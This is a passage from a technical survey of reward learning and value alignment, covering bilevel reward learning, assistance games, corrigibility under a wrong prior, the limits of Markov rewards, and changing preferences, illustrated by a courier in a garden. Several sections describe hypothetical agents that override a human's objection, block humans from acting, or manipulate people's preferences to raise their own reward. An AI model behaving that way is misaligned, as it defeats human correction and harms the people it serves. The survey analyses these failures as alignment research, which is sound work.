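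Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that this repair is incomplete. The usual procedure trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons of its behaviour, fits a new reward and repeats. When it fits the reward, it treats the comparisons as fixed data. Yet the reward determines the policy, and the policy determines which trajectories people will compare. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore treat the two outputs as nested problems:

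- **Upper level:** choose the reward parameters ν that best predict the teacher's comparisons between trajectories produced by the policy π_ν.
- **Lower level:** π_ν is the policy with the highest return under the reward r_ν.

A candidate reward then has to fit the teacher's comparisons of the behaviour that its own optimal policy would produce. In the garden, a reward might fit the teacher's comparisons of walks on the path but also favour trampling the flower beds. A courier that optimised this reward would trample the beds, and the teacher's judgements of those trips would count against the reward.

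To improve ν, the algorithm needs to know how a small change in the reward would change the optimal policy. At the optimum, the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters θ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

∂θ*/∂ν = −(∇²_νθ V)(∇²_θ V)⁻¹

where V is the return under r_ν, and the two factors contain its second derivatives. The usual procedure leaves this term out. The formula requires the lower level to have a single optimal policy, and the matrix to invert has a row and a column for every policy parameter, which makes an exact calculation impractical for large networks. The practical algorithm, A-PARL, alternates several policy updates with one reward update. On simulated robotics tasks, it needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

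The nested formulation addresses the complaint that the reward's training data don't depend on the policy, but predicting the teacher's comparisons well is still a different goal from producing behaviour the teacher likes. A reward function could score well at the upper level because it leads the policy to behaviour whose comparisons are easy to predict, even if the teacher dislikes all of it. PARL's general form allows a designer to score the resulting trajectories directly, which would remove the problem. But this requires a reliable measure of how good a trajectory is, which the teacher was unable to write down.

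## The view that the agent should stay uncertain about the reward

People in the field once considered a simple plan for alignment, which was to use IRL to infer a reward function from a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise that function. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, calls this plan very naive and describes *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a response to some of its problems.

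Under this plan, the agent finishes learning the reward before it acts. It then treats its estimate as final and has no reason to find out more. The agent that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose keeps learning while it acts, so its policy takes the whole interaction so far as input.

### When the courier should ask

Suppose roadworks have lengthened the path to 10 minutes. The courier knows that a = 1 but thinks b is equally likely to be 5 or 20. It can also ask the teacher, which reduces its reward by 1.

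| Plan | Return if b = 5 | Return if b = 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the path | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Cross the lawn | −6 | −21 | −13.5 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −7 | −11 | −9 |

Asking is the best plan, but a courier that plans using the mean reward, with b = 12.5, takes the path without asking and gets −10.

The courier's question would be a waste under any single value of b. The best plan is to cross at once if b is 5 and to take the path at once if b is 20. A method that returns one reward function of this form, however accurate, therefore can't make an agent ask, because the reason to ask comes from uncertainty about b.

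The value of an answer is the average return with the answer minus the best average return without it:

E[max over routes of return] − max over routes of E[return] = −8 − (−10) = 2

The courier should therefore ask only if asking lowers the reward by less than 2. The decision also depends on its beliefs, so if asking lowers the reward by 1, it is worthwhile when the probability that b = 20 is between about 0.09 and 0.75. The courier crosses without asking if the probability is lower and takes the path without asking if it is higher.

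### The assistance game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) turns this into a game with two players, the human and the robot. Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from an MDP and change four of its parts:

- each player has its own set of actions, Aᴴ and Aᴿ
- the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) depend on what both players do
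- the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) has a parameter θ, which comes from a set Θ of possible values
- the starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) covers θ as well as the first state

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ. Only the human sees θ, which is the number b in the courier example. At each step both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can use every past state and action. The human teaches and the robot learns because this raises their shared return, and neither gets a separate bonus for it.

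Fern and colleagues had studied a similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, which treats the human as part of the environment. Modeling the human as a player instead gives them an incentive to teach the agent.

Cooperative games with private information are hard to solve in general, and known methods can take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, and gives the robot an action. The coordinator faces a *partially observed MDP* (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent gets only evidence about the state. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of human and robot policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same return.

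An optimal robot therefore needs to store only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history. With 4 human actions and 10 values of θ, the coordinator still has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible rules to choose from at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also allows for humans who don't act optimally.

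The solution describes the best two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ, but designers can program only the robot's policy.

### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Most IRL assumes that the teacher does the task as well as possible, perhaps with some mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can be a poor way to teach, even when the robot expects the teacher to act this way.

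Their example is a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at first. The human makes two items in any mix while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5, so it plans using the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that the human values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

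Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips to 92θ, and making one of each to 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5, so the robot's assumption that it is watching an expert gives the human a reason to act differently from one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid. A simulated human steered for the first half of the steps, and the robot then started from a random cell and had to do well by itself. The rewards had either 3 or 10 features, and the robot learned them by maximum entropy IRL. The expert demonstrations maximised reward. The instructive demonstrations chose the trajectory τ that maximised

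φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature totals, and φ_θ is the average totals the robot would expect from someone with reward θ. η sets how much reward the human gives up to make the demonstration clearer. In one grid with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the best cell and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The instructive demonstration visited both areas.

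Over 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations led to less regret and to more accurate rewards by two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three). The difference is very consistent, though these figures don't measure its size. In a further test that varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be, regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many rewards that favour the same route.

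The human in these tests was a program that knew how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

### What assistance adds to reward learning

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares assistance with reward learning. Rohin Shah explained its argument on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has one module that estimates what people want and another that acts on the estimate. An assistant does both at once, so it can plan to learn something later and then act on it.

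In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A system that has to settle its estimate of the reward before it acts can't form this plan.

The plan also keeps the robot's options open, because the crust works with any of the fillings. The courier can do the same by waiting. Suppose asking its question lowers the reward by 1 because the teacher is a minute away. Waiting that minute at the gate has no value in itself under either value of b, and is worthwhile only because both routes are still available when the answer comes.

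The next advantage Shah describes is that an assistant asks only about what it needs to know. A household robot trying to learn the whole reward function might ask Alice when she likes to eat dinner and where she would like to hide if Martians landed, because both answers are informative about her reward. The robot needs its planning module to recognise that the second answer will probably never affect what it does, so it can postpone that question until a landing is expected.

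An assistant can also learn from what people do and help them in the same episode. If Alice starts gathering ingredients for a pie, the assistant can fetch the mixing bowl. An IRL system would typically watch her make the whole pie and help the next time.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before the robot acts. An optimal assistant therefore can't do worse than an optimal reward learner with the same information. Shah stresses that the argument is about mathematically optimal agents and doesn't explain how to build them. He also distinguishes how people train a system from how it behaves afterwards. Training on human feedback could produce a system that behaves like a reward learner or one that behaves like an assistant.

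### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Until recently, the tests of assistance games were tiny, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a complete arrangement of blocks, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ are possible. Each correct placement or removal earns both players +1, and each incorrect one −1. The plans come from a dataset of houses built by people, with separate houses for training and testing.

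For a fixed model of the human, finding the best assistant is an ordinary POMDP, but PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to solve it. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. The assistant learned early that placing blocks tended to lose points, so it stopped building. When they rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for correct ones, it built 7% of the house. They warn that with this reward the problem is no longer an assistance game, and that the change could be dangerous because an assistant might stop the human from acting in order to do the work itself.

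Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go:

1. A neural network reads the history h and predicts four things: a good next action, the future return, the block type at each place in the finished house, and the human's next action.
2. A tree search simulates possible futures. It chooses an assistant action, samples a human action from the network's prediction, and scores the step by averaging over the goals the network considers possible:

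   R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h′), summing over θ

3. The program trains the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the goals, human actions and returns that actually occurred.

The history h′ includes the human's simulated action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn from it. Memory was essential. In a smaller test, the full assistant built 25% of the house, while a version without the network's memory layers built −1%, meaning that it set construction back slightly.

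The method also needs a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared several models with them:

| Model of the human | Prediction error on people building alone (lower is better) | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained to maximise reward | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, trained to maximise reward | 6.85 | 100% |
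| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates the noisy-choice model, predicted people worst. The two models trained to maximise reward also produced the least helpful assistants. Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, probably because its errors compounded. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore chose a model that combines cloning with search. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) deals with human error differently, using an assistant that gives advice and infers the person's biases and reward together, to the extent that they matter for its decisions.

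Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two that learned by imitation. The pretrained one learned to predict the actions of a simulated builder from 10,000 episodes, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The fine-tuned one then learned to copy a human assistant. All three worked with the simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
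|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with 16 people, each participant built a house once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an experienced human player. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others like them.

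The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human assistant, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best. Much of AssistanceZero's advantage may come from its long practice in simulation, with a reward computed from the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained on a reward learned from human comparisons, because more than half of the actions in the game are movements and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can plan well while uncertain among a vast number of goals, but not that it does better than one with a learned reward.

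The designers also knew more than MDP\R allows. They had a collection of realistic goals and a correct formula for scoring any house against any goal. They withheld only which goal was right. Nobody has such a formula for most of what people want.

### Teachers who are still learning, and preferences that change

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the first assumption. A person arranging a desk, for instance, may have to try several layouts to learn which is comfortable. The paper models this as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. In each round the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and only the human sees the reward.

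If the human already knows the arms' average rewards but sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can simply pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often. Its expected total regret then stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts. With two arms whose average rewards differ by 1, the bound is about 2.5 if the human suggests the better arm 90% of the time and about 50 if they do so 60% of the time.

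The same robot can fail with a human who is still learning. If the human always suggests the arm that has done best so far, early bad luck can make the better arm look worse. The robot then keeps pulling the other arm, so the human never sees evidence that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck this way forever. A robot that models the human's learning can prevent this by trying every arm from time to time, so the human finds out what each is like.

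Humans who learn better aren't always easier for a robot to help. When each reward is 0 or 1, a human might suggest the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. Alone, this human keeps making mistakes at a constant rate. But the robot can infer the last reward from each suggestion, so it can run the best known bandit strategy and do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues' result supports the main claim of CIRL, that a teacher's behaviour should be judged by what it communicates as well as by what it achieves.

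Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the preference change from round to round. In each of T rounds the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Their measure, *assistance regret*, is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

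They give learning algorithms for both players whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) when α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63). If the players start with a shared codebook linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the regret grows only as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall from 63% of the best possible reward after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 per round without the codebook and 0.01 with it.

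Searching directly for the best pair of policies is impractical even in small games. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by rewriting the task as a problem with diminishing returns, for which good approximate methods exist. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 1 − 1/e unless the complexity classes RP and NP, which researchers believe to be different, are equal. So better algorithms won't remove the computational difficulty, although particular games may be much easier than the worst case.

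Their guarantee assumes that the human also follows a learning algorithm. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which MDP\R rules out.

### When the prior is wrong

An uncertain agent has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence about the reward. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's prior. Suppose the path still takes 10 minutes and the courier signals that it will cross the lawn. The teacher objects 95% of the time if b = 20, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if b = 5. If the teacher objects, a courier that started with even odds now assigns probability 0.95 to b = 20 and takes the path.

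A courier that started with a probability of 0.01 for b = 20 raises it only to 0.16 after the teacher objects. It then estimates that the lawn returns −8.4 on average and the path −10, so it crosses the lawn despite the objection. If b is really 20, the teacher's return is 11 lower than it would have been on the path. The courier would not have asked beforehand either, because it expected an answer to be worth only 0.11. A second, independent objection would raise the probability to 0.78 and change the courier's mind, if the teacher had time to make one. If the courier had ruled out b = 20 from the start, no number of objections would change its mind.

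The incentive to defer therefore comes from the agent's uncertainty over a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one, and designers have to build in that uncertainty. An agent that is confidently wrong about the reward has the same objective and reasons the same way as one that defers.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) presents a case in which a much milder prior leaves the human unable to correct the robot. The human and the robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block, and the robot places the last.

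The robot uses ordinary IRL and assumes that the human builds as if alone. Someone who wants A would then place the block at the side, and someone who wants B would do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, a block at the side can raise it to at most

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, so the robot places the last block on top and completes B. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot places one at the side and also completes B, so a person who wants A can't get it. Making the human more reliable doesn't help, because the formula already assumes a perfect builder.

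Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the human to teach. Someone who wants B has a slight reason to place the first block on top, because that rules out A. A robot that expects this takes a first block at the side as a sign of A. With a perfectly rational human, it becomes certain of A after that one move, from any nonzero prior on A.

They prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signals and the human can send them without lowering the human's reward. The time this takes is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, so it is fast for two shapes but impossible for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The proof doesn't cover the office-supplies game, because sending the signal there lowers the human's reward by 0.02.

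The human also has to be extremely reliable. If the prior for A is 0.1 and the imagined robot's own noise parameter is 1, then by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas, a block at the side raises the probability of A to only 0.14 when the human's β is 1, to 0.48 when it is 10 and to 0.86 when it is 20. The signal works because someone who wants B has a slight preference for starting on top, but a less careful person may not act on it. The block-building tests used simulated humans, so they don't show whether real people would act on it. Other researchers have argued that robots that expect teaching are more easily misled when people don't teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do.

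*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses neither a prior over rewards nor reward inference. Its assistant acts to increase the human's influence over what happens next, a quantity called *empowerment*, so that the human can finish tasks in fewer steps. The method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. But more influence doesn't always mean more reward. A courier that only tried to keep the teacher in control might wait at the gate for orders when the teacher would prefer that it deliver the parcel.

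## The view that no single reward function is being withheld

A courier that is uncertain about b still assumes that one value of b is correct. The other two views also depend on a correct answer, because they use R* to score a policy or a learned reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call a broad version of this assumption the *reward hypothesis*. In Richard Sutton's formulation, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If what a teacher wants can't be described this way, more data won't help, because there is no R* to find.

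### Wishes that no reward function expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a designer's goal from the reward that conveys it to an agent. The goal can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. The paper proves that each of these three types includes some goals that no *Markov reward* (one that depends only on the current step) can express. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward function must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

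One of their counterexamples works like this in the courier's garden. The courier passes two flower beds and can go left or right of each. To spread the wear, the teacher wants it to pass one bed on the left and the other on the right, in either order. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at the two beds, with γ = 1. The wanted policies return

r₁(left) + r₂(right) and r₁(right) + r₂(left)

The returns of the two wanted policies are made up of the same four numbers as the returns of the two unwanted policies, left–left and right–right. If both wanted policies earn the highest possible return V, the unwanted returns also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so each must equal V. Any reward function that makes the wanted policies optimal therefore makes the unwanted ones optimal too.

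Abel and colleagues also try a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. This helps in some cases. If only right–right is unacceptable, a penalty of 1 for each right turn gives it a value of −2 and gives the other three policies 0, −1 and −1. The looser standard doesn't help the teacher who wants to spread the wear, because the acceptable pair of policies has the same total value as the unacceptable pair, so both acceptable policies can't beat both unacceptable ones.

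To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets aren't a sample of what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often real wishes have this problem. They also prove that a wish can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both, which bears on the claim that rewards transfer well.

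Any single policy that always takes the same action in each state has a reward function that it maximizes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by giving +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. So there is always a reward function for the path-taking courier, but this one only restates the policy and therefore transfers no better than the policy does.

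### When a reward function does exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a teacher's preferences between *histories*, which are finite records of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward represents these preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the teacher prefers one or is indifferent.
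- **Transitivity:** a teacher who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the teacher prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1.

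The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a utility u(h) for every whole history h. A designer can turn that utility into rewards by paying the agent the change in u at each step, but those rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes this dependence, because it implies

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

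The flower-bed example violates the fifth condition because going right at the second bed is better after a left turn and worse after a right turn, and the factor γ(t) can only shrink a difference, not reverse it.

The usual reply is to enlarge the state. If the state at the second bed records which side of the first the courier passed on, a reward of 1 for changing sides produces the behavior the teacher wants. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others showed in 2022 that a simple way of constructing states resolves this type of counterexample.

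The reply can greatly increase the number of states. A courier that had to remember its exact route past 20 beds would need about a million versions of the final state. The reply also complicates the formal problem, in which the states are given and only the reward is missing. A designer who doesn't know what the teacher cares about may not know what the states should record. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of wanting to keep a promise, which a Markov reward can express only if the state includes the promise.

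A larger state also doesn't help when one of the other conditions fails. Suppose the teacher wants the fastest service that crosses the lawn on at most half of trips. Crossing half the time is then better than always taking the path. Mixing each plan with an equal chance of always crossing raises the first to 75% of trips, which breaks the limit, and the second to 50%, which is allowed. The preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can also violate continuity. A designer can still impose such a limit as a separate constraint, but the goal is then no longer a single reward.

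Other ways to state goals can't express every goal either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a ranking of policies that temporal logic can express and Markov rewards can't. Temporal logic expresses goals as conditions such as "eventually reach the door". But in a deterministic environment, a policy either meets such a condition or doesn't, so temporal logic can't rank three policies from best to worst.

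### Three householders

So far there has been one teacher. Suppose instead that three householders share the garden. All have a = 1, but their values of b are 5, 1 and 1.

| Route | Householder with b = 5 | Householder with b = 1 | Householder with b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lawn | −6 | −2 | −2 | −3.33 |

The average favours the path, although two of the three householders prefer the lawn. A majority vote would favour the lawn.

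The average also depends on how each person's weights are scaled. Suppose a designer rescales each householder's weights to add up to 1, giving 1/6 for time and 5/6 for the lawn in the first case, and 1/2 for each in the others. Nobody's own ranking changes, but the path now averages −1.17 and the lawn −1, so the lawn has the higher average. Knowing each person's choices perfectly wouldn't determine which scale is right.

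Pooling the householders' answers hides the disagreement. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, they choose the path with probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.27, so their combined answers split almost evenly between the two routes. A single reward fitted to those answers has b just below 2, which describes a person who hardly cares which way the courier goes, unlike any of the three householders. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a related criticism of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. Annotators considered whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training combined their judgements into one reward signal, which treated deep moral commitments and superficial preferences alike.

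An alternative is a *vector-valued reward*, which keeps a separate number for each thing people value. The courier would record minutes and crossings separately, and each householder would have their own weights for the two. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn both parts from comparisons. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means in practice but differ in how much it matters to them. Each person compares pairs of trajectories overall and also by each value, for instance by which is safer. The method then works as follows:

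1. Train one reward network per value, shared by everyone, and sort people into provisional groups with different weights.
2. Train a policy that takes a group's weights as an input, so that it can act for any group.
3. At intervals, ask some of the people to compare trajectories from the agent's recent practice.
4. Move each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall comparisons, then update the weights and reward networks.

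The objective rewards accurate predictions of each person's comparisons but also favours groups that really differ, which discourages giving everyone a group of their own.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulated societies. In one, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the other, 28 car users weighed reaching the destination, safety and comfort. They compared their method with an earlier version that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, and with an existing multi-objective method that doesn't look for groups by itself.

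| Society | Method | Individual comparisons predicted | Largest loss from the groups' policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| | Existing multi-objective method | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| | New method | 96.8% | 0.2 |
| Car users | Fixed comparisons only | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| | Existing multi-objective method | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| | New method | 90.8% | 1.5 |

Each loss is the gap in weighted reward between a method's policies and the best ones known. The method in the first row predicted over 90% of the firefighters' comparisons, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless, so judging rewards by how well they fit people's answers can be misleading.

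The new method's advantage over the existing one is clear for the firefighters and small for the car users. The new method found four or five groups among firefighters created with five sets of weights, but only four to six among car users created with 14. All the people were programs, and the researchers had built them to agree on the meaning of each value. The experiments therefore don't test the assumption of near-agreement, which may be the hardest one to meet with real people.

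This approach drops the single reward function but still gives each person one of their own, a weighted sum, which requires that all of a person's values be convertible into one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that they always are. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. An indifferent person would choose whichever option was slightly improved, but this person might still have no preference. Their preferences violate completeness, so no set of weights can represent them.

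Knowing the groups also doesn't settle what the courier should do with a lawn that all three householders share. McKinlay and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their review, defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups.

### Preferences that change

Methods for fine-tuning language models treat people's preferences as both static and uniform, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences are static. It defines the *Dynamic Reward MDP*, which adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) let the agent's actions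 change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have.

Suppose a householder starts with b = 5 but stops minding after the first crossing, so that b falls to 0 and stays there. Over ten trips, the path returns −30 whatever b is. Crossing the lawn every time returns −60 by the householder's initial reward and −10 by the final one. Scoring each crossing by the householder's reward at the time gives −6 − 9 = −15. The path is therefore better by the initial reward, and the lawn is better by the other two ways of scoring.

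Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to the courier, assuming that without the courier the parcels would arrive by the path and b would stay at 5.

| Objective | Courier's choice | Main weakness, according to Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person's reward at each moment | Lawn | Encourages the agent to make people easier to satisfy |
| Their final reward | Lawn | Ignores every earlier objection |
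| Their initial reward | Path | Can lock in preferences the person would have outgrown |
| The rewards they would have had without the AI | Path | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Their reward at each moment, with influence on it forbidden | Path | Often permits only inaction |
| Their present reward, one step at a time | Path | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
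| One reward the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to say which reward is correct |
| No worse than the AI's absence under any of the rewards | Path | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first objective. Standard training of language models on human feedback comes closest to the second, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

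Scoring by the initial reward can lead to misery, even though it seems the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates every step at −10.

Enlarging the state doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A designer can add θ to the state and give each state the reward that the person would assign in it, but that is just the first objective in the table. The states, probabilities and rewards don't determine the right objective either. They are the same whether the householder stopped minding because the grass turned out to be hardy or just gave up complaining. In the first case the final opinion is better informed and should probably count, but in the second it probably shouldn't.

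Changes in preference are easier to handle when a person is only finding out what they like, because the agent still has a fixed preference to serve. The same is true when a person is wrong about their own reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this but point out that people also change through drift, by choice, or by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In those cases the later preferences aren't simply better informed.

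Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that agents should influence people deliberately. Their agent estimates a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and receives one reward for the task and another for the person's satisfaction. It might slow down to regain someone's trust. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent can influence people for the worse as well as for the better, but argue that ignoring the influence is more dangerous than modelling it.

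Their evidence comes from a small study that instructed students to steer a robot either competently or incompetently. Ratings from observers who didn't know the instructions correlated with those instructions at 0.69. This shows that people notice how well a robot moves, but it doesn't show that the robot changed what they value. The proposal also has the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe, since rewarding an agent for people's satisfaction rewards it for making them easier to satisfy.

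### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for any AI system with a broad role. Their central argument is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference records that one option is better than another but not why. One householder may keep off the lawn to protect the grass, and another to keep a promise to a neighbour. If the grass is replaced with gravel, only the second still has a reason to keep off.

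A designer could add features for such reasons, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this is enough. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires more than reading off a feature of the state, because it involves working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action furthers it.

They also reject the argument that a rational agent must have complete preferences because someone with gaps in their preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Such a person can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

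Giving an agent a different reward function for each context doesn't solve the problem either if the agent adds up its rewards across contexts, because it then has a reason to steer people towards the contexts that give it the most reward. A courier that got more reward for delivering small parcels might persuade the householders to stop ordering large ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow the norms appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The three householders might agree that couriers should stay off the grass except in an emergency and shouldn't try to talk anyone out of this rule. That would settle the disagreement without taking an average, and it would rule out the kind of influence that made the objective ambiguous. But agreement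 may be hard to reach, and rules don't cover every case. If roadworks triple the length of the path and the householders never discussed roadworks, the courier has to work out what they would want, and so has to consider their preferences again.

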